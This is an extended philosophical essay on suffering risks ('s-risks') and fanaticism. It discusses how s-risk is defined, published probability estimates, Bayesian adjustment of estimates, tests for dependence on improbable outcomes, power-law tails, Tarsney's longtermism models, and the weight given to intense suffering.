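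### A hell and a headache

The last argument makes s-risks more probable by including futures in which nearly everyone lives well. Rozas objects to Baumann's definition because it would count a universe full of amazing lives as a very serious s-risk if each life included a few minutes of a very mild unpleasant sensation.

A participant in an online discussion about the term gave a similar example. In one intergalactic civilisation, which is otherwise close to utopia, one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year. In another, everyone is tortured all the time. Both count as s-risks, although the first contains only a tiny fraction of the suffering in the second. He contrasted this with how people use "existential risk". Settling space a few minutes late might lose us one star system out of 10²⁰, which is a greater loss than any in history, but nobody would call it an existential catastrophe.

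The category is so broad that its probability can be high while the probability of its worst members is minute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that civilisation has a 1-in-10 chance of spreading across many galaxies, that every such future contains enough rare pains to meet the definition of an s-risk, and that one in a million of these futures is a hell. The probability of an s-risk is then at least 1 in 10, but the probability of a hell of this kind is 1 in 10 million. Citing the first figure to justify spending money on preventing hells would therefore not answer the charge of fanaticism.

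One response is to tighten the definition. In Daniel's talk, an s-risk involves *severe* suffering on a cosmic scale, which rules out headaches and mild sensations. It still includes a small minority in agony among a vast number of happy people, and a defender in the online discussion thought this was closer to what s-risk researchers have in mind. The critic answered that futures in which one being in a hundred or a thousand is tortured would be so much worse that even someone who cared only about suffering would practically ignore the smaller tragedy, unless the worse futures were correspondingly less likely.

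The relative definition, which requires an amount of suffering that is significant compared with what we expect, handles both examples better. But it weakens the argument from population. If we expect a larger future, we usually expect more suffering in it too, so an outcome has to contain more suffering to count as an s-risk. A stricter comparison also lowers the maximum probability an s-risk can have. If an s-risk had to contain at least 100 times the expected amount of suffering, its probability could not exceed 1 in 100, because otherwise s-risks alone would contribute more than the expected amount. There is no such limit if the suffering only has to be comparable to the expected amount.

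Baumann also replies that the case for reducing s-risks does not depend on very extreme scenarios. He claims only that s-risks as a class are plausible enough and significantly worse in expectation than, for example, the suffering of wild animals on Earth. This claim would be sufficient if much of the expected suffering came from moderately bad s-risks, but Baumann is unsure how that suffering is distributed.

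Rozas would go further and count any future with "substantial amounts of suffering" as an s-risk. He suggests that people who find fanaticism unacceptable could then work on s-risks that are more likely and less severe. This position is coherent, but work on those risks would have to compete with other ways of relieving suffering without the astronomical scale that helped make s-risks look like a priority.

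### Published estimates

Few people have published a probability for s-risks, which are futures with astronomical amounts of total suffering on an unprecedented scale. The clearest figure is Baumann's, which Rozas reports as no lower than 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* focuses on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable". The figure is one author's judgement about a broad category, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the baseline risk is at least as large as the one-in-a-million risks that people routinely guard against.

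Rozas nevertheless says that Baumann overlooks the problem of fanaticism. But someone who ignored every probability below one in a million could still accept Baumann's figure and take the danger seriously, so Baumann can use it to defend his concern about s-risks without relying on fanaticism. He would still need to show that our efforts can reduce the risk appreciably.

His 2020 article relies more on the size of the stakes. Baumann compares three futures, one without severe suffering, one with about as much as today and one with an s-risk. He argues that the difference in suffering between the second and third is so much larger than the difference between the first and second that it seems hard to believe an s-risk is improbable enough to make up for it. If the larger difference were 10 billion times the smaller one, it would still outweigh the low probability of an s-risk as long as that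 probability was above about one in 10 billion. This won't satisfy a critic who objects to multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes. Baumann himself writes that there is "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and Pascalian reasoning. He supports a moderate focus on s-risks and doesn't think that further work on them is orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel estimates that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. To turn this comparison into a probability, we need a figure for extinction. In a database of estimates, Aird (2020) records that participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 5% for superintelligent AI causing human extinction by 2100. If s-risks were even a hundredth as likely as that, their probability would be 1 in 2,000. Daniel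 bases his comparison on the claim that s-risks require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect. But outcomes that require the same technology may not be similarly likely. An AI indifferent to humans might wipe us out without creating anyone who suffers, so the comparison depends on how plausible we find his scenarios of voiceless minds, sentient simulations and conflict.

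The entries on AI in Aird's database concern extinction, existential catastrophe, survival or the loss of future value, and none gives a separate estimate for suffering. The closest may be a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)" effect on humanity in the long run. That description could include an s-risk, but we can't tell from the survey how much of the 5% the researchers would have given to it. Someone who posted the forum question *How likely are “s-risks” (large-scale suffering outcomes) from unaligned AI* had come across the Center on Long-Term Risk's work but still asked whether anyone had published rough probabilities.

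### Are the numbers worth anything?

Estimates of extinction risk differ enormously, even though it has received much more attention than s-risks, and there is no reason to expect estimates of s-risks to be more stable. In Aird's database, the figures for catastrophe from AI range from 0.05% to 50%, partly because they cover different outcomes, periods and causes. The researcher Paul Christiano put the expected loss from failing to align AI with human aims at about 10% of the future's value, but called his numbers "very made up" and said he would give different ones if asked again. James Fodor, who gave the 0.05% figure, said that nobody should take his estimates very seriously. The estimates are also unlikely to be independent, since many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's.

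*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people who have learned to think with numbers can handle probabilities of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000 reasonably well, but will confuse themselves at around one in a billion. Baumann's 1 in 1,000 is within the manageable range. But we get most of our practice with such numbers from events that have happened before, and being able to reason about 1 in 1,000 doesn't help us tell whether the right figure is 1 in 1,000 or one in a billion.

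Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that we should not take such estimates literally. We should treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with what we expected beforehand, giving it less weight the less reliable it is. This is a Bayesian adjustment, and we can apply it to the donor from the previous section. Suppose she starts out believing that programmes at her price prevent about 10⁵ units of suffering, give or take 10⁵, and that their values follow a bell curve. Someone then tells her that the s-risk programme prevents 10⁷ units, but the typical error in this estimate is as large as the estimate itself. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the rule is to average the two figures and weight each by one over the square of its uncertainty:

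adjusted value = (10⁵/10¹⁰ + 10⁷/10¹⁴) ÷ (1/10¹⁰ + 1/10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 units.

The estimate gets one ten-thousandth as much weight as her starting point, so the programme now looks barely better than the rival, which is certain to prevent 100,000 units. If the estimate had been 10⁹ units, with an error also of 10⁹, she would adjust the value to about 100,010, a smaller increase despite the larger estimate. A more reliable estimate would have a much greater effect. If the error in the estimate of 10⁷ were only 10⁵, she would give the estimate and her starting point equal weight and expect the programme to prevent about 5 million units.

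This explains why a mugger gains nothing by raising his offer, but the result depends on the donor's initial beliefs. On her bell curve, a programme that prevents 10⁷ units is 99 standard deviations above the average, so she had practically ruled it out before anyone gave her an estimate. She would discount the estimate less if she thought that a few programmes might be hundreds of times better than the rest, and someone who believes that s-risks are neglected and enormous has a reason to think so. The adjustment is sound, but the two sides still disagree about which initial beliefs to apply it to.

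A philosopher critical of longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, objects to how its defenders choose their starting probabilities, a move he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". When a critic argues that a claim about the future is implausible and has too little evidence behind it, the defender replies that the claim surely deserves *some* probability, perhaps 1%, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high. The philosopher complains that this reply contains no new evidence. Anyone can think up more claims with high stakes, such as that all our descendants will be held captive and made to hear Christmas carols without a break. He says he might well give that one a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most strong claims about the long-term future compete with countless others, and they can't all be true, so most of them must be very improbable.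 Using the gambit repeatedly also weakens the defender's case. If the case depends on three independent claims and each gets 1%, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

One of the writers he had criticised replied that his point had been that we can't ignore a hypothesis just because it is probably false. A hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true can still determine the expected value. He also argued that both sides bear the burden of proof. People can reasonably disagree about what is implausible to begin with, so a critic who starts from a negligible probability has to defend it too.

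Another participant described how assigning respectable probabilities by default can go wrong. Suppose we ask seven-year-olds whether the force of gravity varies with distance to the power of −2, −20 or −200, and 60% choose −2, which is correct, while 20% choose each of the others. If we used these shares as probabilities, the average exponent would be −45.2, which is absurd. The two wrong answers dominate the average because they are extreme, although nobody had any evidence for them.

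The philosopher's examples are mostly about extinction, and s-risks differ from them in ways that help both sides. "Astronomical suffering of some kind" covers an enormous number of possible futures, so it doesn't have to be as improbable as a single detailed story about carols. The Center's precedents are also some evidence, unlike a bare 1%. But the description is that broad only if it includes near-utopias with rare pains, and a particular hell is a more specific claim. One reader argued that extinction risk will fall to a low level and stay there because people generally want humanity to survive and will probably keep working for it. Most people also dislike suffering, which counts somewhat against s-risks, though less against the ones Daniel describes, which indifference is enough to cause.

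Perhaps we shouldn't give a single probability. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* describes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think the probability that the next object will be toothpaste is best given as a range, such as 10% to 80%, though Elga argues against this. DiGiovanni, who works on s-risks, thinks that settling on one number in such cases means favouring some considerations over others for no reason, or at best a very weak one.

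Whether we use a range makes a practical difference. Suppose the donor's programme would remove a millionth of the baseline risk, but she can say only that this risk lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. Her programme then prevents between 10³ and 10⁷ units in expectation, or between a hundredth and a hundred times what the rival prevents. If she gives the top of the range at least a one-in-ten chance of being right, her overall estimate of the risk is at least 1 in 1,000, and the programme does at least ten times as much good as the rival in expectation. DiGiovanni could ask what grounds she has for the one-in-ten figure.

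## How much of the expected suffering comes from the least likely outcomes

Even if everyone accepts the donor's original baseline risk of 1 in 100, her case for acting might depend on a far less likely outcome, because catastrophes can differ greatly in size. In a uniform version of her case, every possible catastrophe involves 10¹⁵ years of severe suffering. In a lopsided version, one in a million involves 10²¹ years and the rest involve 10¹². The average is about 10¹⁵ years in both versions, so her programme still prevents about 10⁷ units in expectation, 100 times as much as the rival. But in the lopsided version, 99.9% of the expected suffering comes from an outcome with a probability of 1 in 100 million.

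### The deletion test

We can test whether a priority depends on unlikely outcomes by removing the worst outcomes until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then comparing the options again. With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, the donor's programme still prevents almost 10⁷ units in the uniform version. In the lopsided version it prevents only 10⁴, a tenth as much as the rival, so its priority depended on the removed outcome.

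The threshold should apply to the combined probability of the outcomes. Any exact number of victims is very improbable, so if we removed every outcome that fell below the threshold on its own, we could remove every possible outcome just by describing each one in enough detail.

The test is only a diagnosis, so running it doesn't commit anyone to ignoring the deleted outcomes when making decisions. The result also depends on what we delete from, which here is the ways the world might go. If we deleted from the effects of the donor's own gift, a threshold of one in a million would leave nothing in either version, because her chance of making any difference is only 10⁻⁸.

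### A power law

Real catastrophes would probably vary in severity. A simple model is a power law, or Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a catastrophe is worse than *s* is (*m*/*s*)^α, where *m* is the smallest severity that counts. The exponent α determines how quickly worse catastrophes become rarer. Catastrophes at least 100 times as bad are 10,000 times rarer if α is 2, but only about 160 times rarer if α is 1.1.

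When α is greater than 1, we can calculate how much of the expected suffering comes from the worst fraction *q* of catastrophes. These are the ones with a severity above *m* × *q*^(−1/α). On a power law, the average severity above any cut-off is α/(α − 1) times the cut-off, and the overall average is α/(α − 1) times *m*. So the worst fraction is on average *q*^(−1/α) times as bad as a typical draw from the whole distribution, and its share of the total is

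*q* × *q*^(−1/α) = *q*^(1 − 1/α).

For example, if α is 1.5, the worst millionth of catastrophes are on average 10,000 times as bad as the average catastrophe, so they contribute 1% of the expected suffering.

| α | Share from the worst 1% | Share from the worst millionth | Share from the worst billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 96% | 87% | 81% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 28% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1% | 0.1% |
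| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

Suppose the donor's programme reduces the risk of every size of catastrophe by the same proportion. If we delete the worst millionth of catastrophes at α = 1.1, the programme still prevents about 7.2 million units, 72 times as much as the rival. The ranking would change only if α were below about 1.0007. But this result depends on the programme's very large initial lead. If it had started out only 20% better than the rival, the same deletion would have put it behind. A programme that worked only against the worst millionth of catastrophes would fail the test at any α.

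### Exponents of 1 or less

If α is exactly 1, each doubling of severity contributes the same expected suffering, so catastrophes of between 1 and 2 trillion years contribute as much as those of between 2 and 4 trillion. If α is below 1, each doubling contributes more than the one before. In both cases, if severity has no upper limit, the expected suffering is infinite and the share from the worst cases is undefined.

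A finite supply of matter and energy would limit how bad a catastrophe could be, but the worst millionth's share of expected suffering would then depend on where that limit is. At α = 1, the share is about 40% if the worst possible catastrophe is 10¹⁰ times as bad as the mildest, and 70% if it is 10²⁰ times as bad. At α = 0.5 with the higher limit, the share is 99.99%, and the donor's programme would fail the test even with its hundredfold advantage.

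In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a distribution for the value of humanity's future that has no defined expected value. He proposes an extension of expected value theory to handle such cases. Anyone who accepts his argument needs an extension, his or a similar one, before applying the deletion test, because otherwise there is no original total to compare with.

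Several kinds of disaster seem to have exponents below 1. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson 2007) collects published estimates of the exponent for deaths: 0.26 for some plagues, 0.41 for wars and earthquakes, and 0.58 for hurricanes, but 1.35 for floods and 1.4 for terrorist attacks. If the estimates for wars hold at the largest scales, most expected war deaths come from wars that would kill a large fraction of humanity. The worst millionth would contribute about 2% of the expected suffering if s-risks resembled terrorist attacks, but could contribute nearly all of it if they resembled wars.

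We have no good way to tell which comparison is better. Hanson warns that the exponents are known only for the range of sizes in the data, and that researchers dispute whether a power law is the right model. Extrapolation is unstable even for war, which has extensive records. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits many distributions to annual war deaths and gets probabilities of extinction up to about 5%, which the author considers far too high. Power laws fitted only to the most extreme years give astronomically low probabilities, because the frequency of conflicts falls abruptly once annual deaths exceed about 0.1% of the world's population.

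For s-risks there are no records to fit. We also couldn't measure the exponent by waiting and counting, because it describes our uncertainty about a single future, whereas the exponent for wars describes how often wars of various sizes happen. So someone can use the table to see what follows from her beliefs about the worst cases, but not to decide which beliefs to have.

### Should s-risk work concentrate on the worst cases?

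Baumann examined this question in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). One version of the hypothesis he considers is that the worst 1% of futures contain more than half of the expected suffering. If suffering across futures follows a power law, this is true only when α is below about 1.18.

The worst outcomes might account for most of the expected suffering. Most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse than the rest. Researchers have also described specific ways that extreme suffering could come about, such as threats. But Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out large-scale threats, and people can tell equally vivid stories about a third world war. He also doubts that the amount of suffering varies unusually widely between possible futures, since wars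 also differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Present-day suffering isn't clearly concentrated in one source either. Industrial fishing and insect farming might rival factory farming, which may look like by far the largest source.

The answer also depends on what we count as an outcome. If we compare the total suffering in each possible future, a few futures may account for most of the expected suffering simply because we don't know how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. Baumann prefers to compare how much suffering we should expect from each state that civilisation might settle into, such as a more or less cooperative one. He isn't convinced that these expectations differ by more than about six orders of magnitude.

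Baumann suggests that future suffering may be the product of many independent factors, including how much agents cooperate and what they value. This would give a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. If the middle 95% of outcomes spanned six orders of magnitude in severity, the worst 1% of outcomes would contribute nearly 90% of the expected suffering, but the worst millionth only about 11%. So worst cases can dominate in his sense without making the priority of s-risks depend on tiny probabilities.

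He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. Baumann (2020), in *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, is similarly cautious about the argument that we should act as if the future will contain a great deal of suffering because our efforts would matter more if it did. He thinks such arguments justify moderate changes of priority but shouldn't be taken at face value.

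DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, is more favourable to a worst-case focus. He thinks preventing the worst outcomes looks more promising than trying to remove all suffering from typical futures, because some futures could be far worse than typical ones and avoiding them may be easier than ensuring a utopia. But he accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Baumann adds that some futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there. If so, we should work on other futures, even if the worst ones account for most of the total suffering.

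Even a very unequal distribution doesn't imply that we should concentrate on a few scenarios. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* gives the example of a large collection of American English in which only 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of the text, but working on 135 different sources of suffering would not be a narrow focus. Similarly, the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth in 2007, but they were more than three million people who made their money in many different ways.

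The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks a broad strategy might prevent more suffering overall, even if it does less about the very worst scenarios. Recruiting more people to the cause could help with many risks at once, and there may be easy opportunities to reduce each one. We might also be wrong about which scenarios are worst. The Center compares a narrow strategy to trying to draw the longest of a hundred tickets when we are mostly guessing at their lengths.

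DiGiovanni thinks targeted work may be less likely to backfire because it changes fewer things. But a broad programme does better on the deletion test. If it reduces many s-risks of different sizes, it can keep most of its expected value when the worst ones are excluded from the calculation, whereas a programme aimed at one extreme scenario may have none left.

### Tarsney's models

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney does a detailed calculation of this kind for human survival. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. He chooses most of his assumptions to make the second option look bad.

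He first supposes that if humanity devoted all its labour for 1,000 years to survival, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so it raises the chance of survival by *p* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

How much this is worth depends on how long the difference lasts. A later disaster might destroy civilisation anyway, or another intelligent species might replace us if we died out. After either event, it would no longer matter whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none happens within *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

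In Tarsney's steady-state model, people stay on Earth and enjoy *v* = 6 billion years of healthy life per calendar year, for up to *T* = 500 million years. The expected value of the extinction work is

*p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

which is roughly *pv*/*r* unless *r* is extremely small. The work beats public health only if *r* is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one such event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this a very demanding condition.

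In his cubic growth model, people start settling other stars after 1,000 years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around an average star. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so the value in the integral grows too. Under this model, extinction work is the better option if *r* is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. Over some ranges, a tenfold fall in *r* makes the work about 10,000 times as valuable.

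These results use a single best guess or cautious estimate for each quantity. But we don't know which model is right, and a small chance of a much larger future can dominate the calculation. If Tarsney specified whole probability distributions, the result would be extremely sensitive to their tails, which he would have to guess, so he instead proposes minimum probabilities that he thinks it would be overconfident to go below. He gives space settlement a probability of 1 in 1,000. If it happens, he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is at most one in a million, and a one in a million chance that people use the whole energy output of stars to run simulated minds, with the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives per star. He assigns the rest of the probability to pessimistic assumptions.

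| Favourable assumptions included | Their combined probability | Minimum value of extinction work (public health = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Space settlement | 10⁻³ | 0.000012 |
| Space settlement and low *r* | 10⁻⁶ | 47 |
| Space settlement and simulated minds | 10⁻⁹ | 1,110 |
| All three | 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |

We can apply the deletion test to these figures by first removing the simulated minds, which lowers the value of extinction work from 160 billion times that of public health to 47 times. If we also remove the stable, spacefaring future, public health is about 80,000 times more valuable than extinction work. That future has a probability of one in a million, but the chance that this $1 million causes it is only 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

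Tarsney runs a similar test. He orders each option's possible results from worst to best, cuts the same probability off both ends, and looks for the smallest cut that changes the choice. He says that on his pessimistic assumptions, the advantage of work to prevent extinction over public health could well depend on a combination of events with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less. But someone who thought that $1 million could reduce the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁷, and that each favourable assumption was more likely than not, might have to ignore a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before preferring public health. He admits that the measure is flawed because a tiny cut can also change the choice when two options are almost equally good.

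Excluding the least likely outcomes at both extremes matters for s-risks too. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* points out that alien civilisations might also cause astronomical suffering, so humanity's effect on the total could be an extreme increase or an extreme reduction. Excluding only the futures in which humanity causes vast suffering, while keeping equally unlikely ones in which it prevents vast suffering, would bias the result.

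The probabilities in Tarsney's calculation are matters of judgement. One reviewer thought the chance of star-powered minds or of settling space at 80% of the speed of light might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their enormous value irrelevant. Tarsney finds that overconfident, since the technologies look feasible and a future civilisation would have reasons to want the resources. He concludes that the case for extinction work is robust for someone who always maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends very heavily on minuscule probabilities.

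Tarsney's numbers don't transfer to s-risks, but he intends his models to cover any attempt to make a lasting difference. DiGiovanni describes s-risk work in similar terms, as steering the world away from states that are prone to vast suffering and hard to leave. Tarsney suspects that changes to values and institutions are easier to undo than extinction, and more likely to happen later without our help. If so, *r* would be higher for s-risk work that promotes better norms. In the cubic model, if *r* were ten times as high, such work could lose 99.99% of its expected value.

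## Giving extra weight to intense suffering

The donor has so far compared two programmes that prevent severe suffering. Hers prevents 10⁷ years of it in expectation, and its rival prevents 10⁵. But many of the other things she could fund do a different kind of good. Work on human survival, for example, could lead to a great many happy lives. To compare that with preventing suffering, she has to decide how much happiness would outweigh a given amount of suffering. The more weight she gives suffering, the smaller the reduction in suffering risk that would justify funding her programme.

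Suppose a year of severe suffering counts *w* times as much as a year of happiness, where *w* is the intensity weight. The programme is then worth *w* × *r* × *D*. If the rival adds *B* happy years, the two are equally good when *r* = *B*/(*wD*), compared with *r* = *B*/*D* without the weight. Making *w* 1,000 times larger therefore changes the comparison as much as making the reduction in risk 1,000 times larger.

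If the rival is certain to add 10⁹ happy years, then at *w* = 1 the programme would have to lower the risk by one in a million to match it. The programme lowers the risk by only one in 100 million, so the rival is 100 times better in expectation. At *w* = 1,000, the break-even reduction falls to one in a billion, and the programme is 10 times better. Raising *w* reverses the result without changing the probability of the catastrophe or of the donor's success.

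If the rival also relieves severe suffering, *w* multiplies both sides and cancels.

| Rival programme | *w* = 1 | *w* = 100 | *w* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10⁹ happy years | Rival better, 100 to 1 | Equal | S-risk programme better, 10 to 1 |
| Prevents 10⁵ years of equally severe suffering | S-risk programme better, 100 to 1 | The same | The same |
| Prevents 10⁹ years of equally severe suffering | Rival better, 100 to 1 | The same | The same |

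So a heavy weight can justify putting s-risks ahead of happiness or survival, but not ahead of torture that is happening now. It can even strengthen the case for relieving present suffering instead. Suppose only 1% of the suffering in the catastrophe is extreme enough to have a weight of 1,000, and the rest has a weight of 1. The average weight is then about 11, and the programme is worth 1.1 × 10⁸. A rival that prevents 10⁵ years of extreme suffering today is worth 10⁸, so the programme's lead shrinks from a factor of 100 to 1.1.

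The weight can also change whether survival is worth promoting. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* proposes that anyone trying to shape the long-term future should ask how much good it takes to make up for a given amount of bad, and how much bad to expect for each unit of good. If we expect one year of extreme suffering for every 100 happy years, the future is good on balance when *w* is below 100 and bad when it is above. At *w* = 1,000, a donor with these expectations would consider work to prevent extinction harmful unless it also made the future better.

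### How much worse are the worst pains?

*w* might be large for two reasons. Extreme suffering might feel far more intense than ordinary happiness, or suffering might matter more than happiness of the same intensity. Both could be true. If a year of torture is 100 times as intense as a pleasant year, and suffering counts one and a half times as much as equally intense happiness, *w* is 150.

Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, argues that the worst pains are orders of magnitude more intense than mild ones. He begins with Weber's law, according to which we notice proportional differences rather than absolute ones. For example, someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. Gómez-Emilsson thinks that with pain and pleasure, the feeling itself becomes vastly stronger, and we are just bad at telling large amounts apart. Alternatively,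 our senses might compress a strong stimulus before we feel it, in which case the feeling would vary only moderately.

He points out that people who design pain scales often describe them this way. The entomologist Justin Schmidt was stung by more than 80 kinds of insect and rated the stings from 1 to 4. He said each step was about ten times as painful as the one before, so a sting rated 4 would hurt about 1,000 times as much as one rated 1. On a scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is meant to be ten times as intense as a 5.

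Gómez-Emilsson also surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. He asked about their worst and best experiences, and how many times worse the worst was than the second worst. He kept 97 responses after removing those that bots seemed to have written. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), a journal article based on the same responses, reports a median answer of 2. Going from 1 to 100 takes only six or seven doublings, so the article tentatively concludes that the most intense pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In the responses suitable for this comparison, 86% of people described a bigger gap between their two worst pains than their ratings out of 10 implied, possibly because the scale didn't go high enough.

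This is weak evidence for any particular number. Participants compared only their most extreme experiences, and nobody asked them whether six such doublings separate a mild pain from the worst one. Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges that the survey lacked rigour. It didn't specify whether to judge the worst minute or the worst month, or whether to include emotional pain. The death of their father was among the experiences people named most often. Someone who calls that twice as bad as a broken leg may mean that the grief lasted longer, or that it changed more of their life.

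The median answer for pleasures was also 2. If bliss varies in intensity as widely as pain does, the survey gives a reason to care about extremes of both kinds, but not to favour suffering. The survey could support a high *w* against a rival that makes people's lives a little more pleasant. But the difference in intensity may largely disappear if the rival would fill the future with bliss, leaving only whatever extra moral weight suffering has.

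### How people trade happiness against suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) measured how much extra moral weight people give to suffering. In one experiment, 474 Americans imagined either a world of 1,000 people, some with experiences like falling in love and the rest with experiences like torture, or lives that mixed the two. They then said what share would have to be happy for the whole to be better than nothing. The average answer was about 75%, or three parts happiness to one part suffering.

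Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so this experiment couldn't show whether participants gave suffering extra weight or just thought there was more of it. In another experiment, the researchers told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and more than a third of participants said 50% or 51%, which means they gave suffering almost no extra weight.

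These ratios are far too small to help the donor. At *w* = 3, she would still lose to the rival that adds 10⁹ happy years by about 33 to 1. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from the same research that most people's views imply a priority on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. Even if that is right, with weights this small, nearly all the support for that priority has to come from how many beings would suffer and how likely we are to prevent it.

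The true ratios for extreme suffering might be much larger, because people seem to be poor at answering such questions. In a third experiment, 356 participants saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with +1 only slightly better than neutral. If we take the scale literally, balancing one person at −100 takes 100 people at +1, even if suffering gets no extra weight, so about 99% of the population would have to be happy. The average answer was 82%, or fewer than five happy people for each suffering person. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, about 1% would have been enough, but the average answer was 62%. Participants apparently stayed too close to the middle of the percentage range.

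Averaging percentages also hides strong views. Someone who requires a million happy people for each tortured one answers 99.9999%, which raises the average barely more than an answer of 95% would.

The same experiment tested whether the extra weight grows with intensity. Participants wanted 72% of people to be happy when both states were extreme and 65% when both were mild. This is some evidence that the weight grows, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

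The extra weight disappeared in a further experiment with 157 participants. People judged that adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million neutral people was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad. A commenter in *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, thought ordinary people's views looked inconsistent and asked what philosophers should learn from them. *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, a set of reviews, suggests testing whether people's answers change when they have other options to consider and more time to reflect.

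Caviola and colleagues also describe a pilot study in which people demanded far more happiness to outweigh suffering. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and the lowest number of minutes of pleasure that would change anyone's mind was 800. When the pleasure instead went to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

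If these answers were exchange rates between pain and pleasure, *w* would be at least 800 and often unlimited. But the researchers asked people what they would do, not which outcome was better. Someone might refuse to hurt a stranger even if they thought the world would be better with both the pain and the pleasure than with neither.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

On some ethical views, no amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* asks whether anything can morally make up for such suffering. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues that comparing it with the most intense pleasure only strengthens the case for giving the suffering priority. He thinks imposing extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse than imposing a very unpleasant experience for the sake of a very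 pleasant one.

A lexical threshold is a level beyond which nothing can outweigh suffering. For suffering beyond it, the weight *w* is unlimited, and the break-even reduction *B*/(*wD*) falls to zero. If we combine a threshold with probabilities in the usual way, even the slightest reduction in the risk of such suffering outranks any amount of lesser good.

This goes further than negative fanaticism, which requires a worse disaster as the probability gets smaller. Here, one tortured person is bad enough at every probability, so the verdict is the same at 1 in 100 and at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If s-risks are likely, some other rule might support the same choice, but this rule is still fanatical. A threshold also doesn't favour preventing s-risks over preventing torture today, because both are beyond it and the donor must still compare them.

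Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for absolute moral rules. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use the example of a skier who is endangering several other people's lives. We could save them by killing him, but we don't know whether he is endangering them on purpose. A rule that we must never kill someone who poses a threat unintentionally leaves open how sure we have to be that he is doing it on purpose before we may kill him.

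Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory on which one consideration outranks any amount of another. He thinks such a theory can treat risk in three ways, and that none is acceptable:

- **Every chance counts.** Almost anything we do has some chance of affecting whether someone is tortured, so lesser goods would matter only when those chances were exactly equal. Huemer's own example is someone who thinks an artistic masterpiece outranks any improvement to lives that are barely worth living. She should spend all her charitable money on art, since anyone given training has some chance of producing a masterpiece.
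- **Only certainty counts.** We are almost never certain that an action will cause or prevent torture, so the threshold would almost never affect a decision.
- **Chances count above a cut-off.** This avoids both extremes, but the verdict can depend on how we divide up our actions.

To show the problem with a cut-off, Huemer imagines that you have $20,000 to give away. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has slightly less than the required chance of producing a masterpiece. A cut-off then implies that you should give both sums to the poor if you consider the gifts one at a time, but support both artists if you consider them together, because the chance of at least one masterpiece is above the cut-off. The same problem arises for grants to reduce s-risks, as with the 100,000 donors whose separate reductions of 10⁻⁸ add up to 10⁻³.

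One could reply that we should judge a series of actions together. Huemer applies this to a rule against punishing innocent people. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of the cut-off. After roughly 1,000 convictions, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person reaches the cut-off, and the court could hardly convict anyone else.

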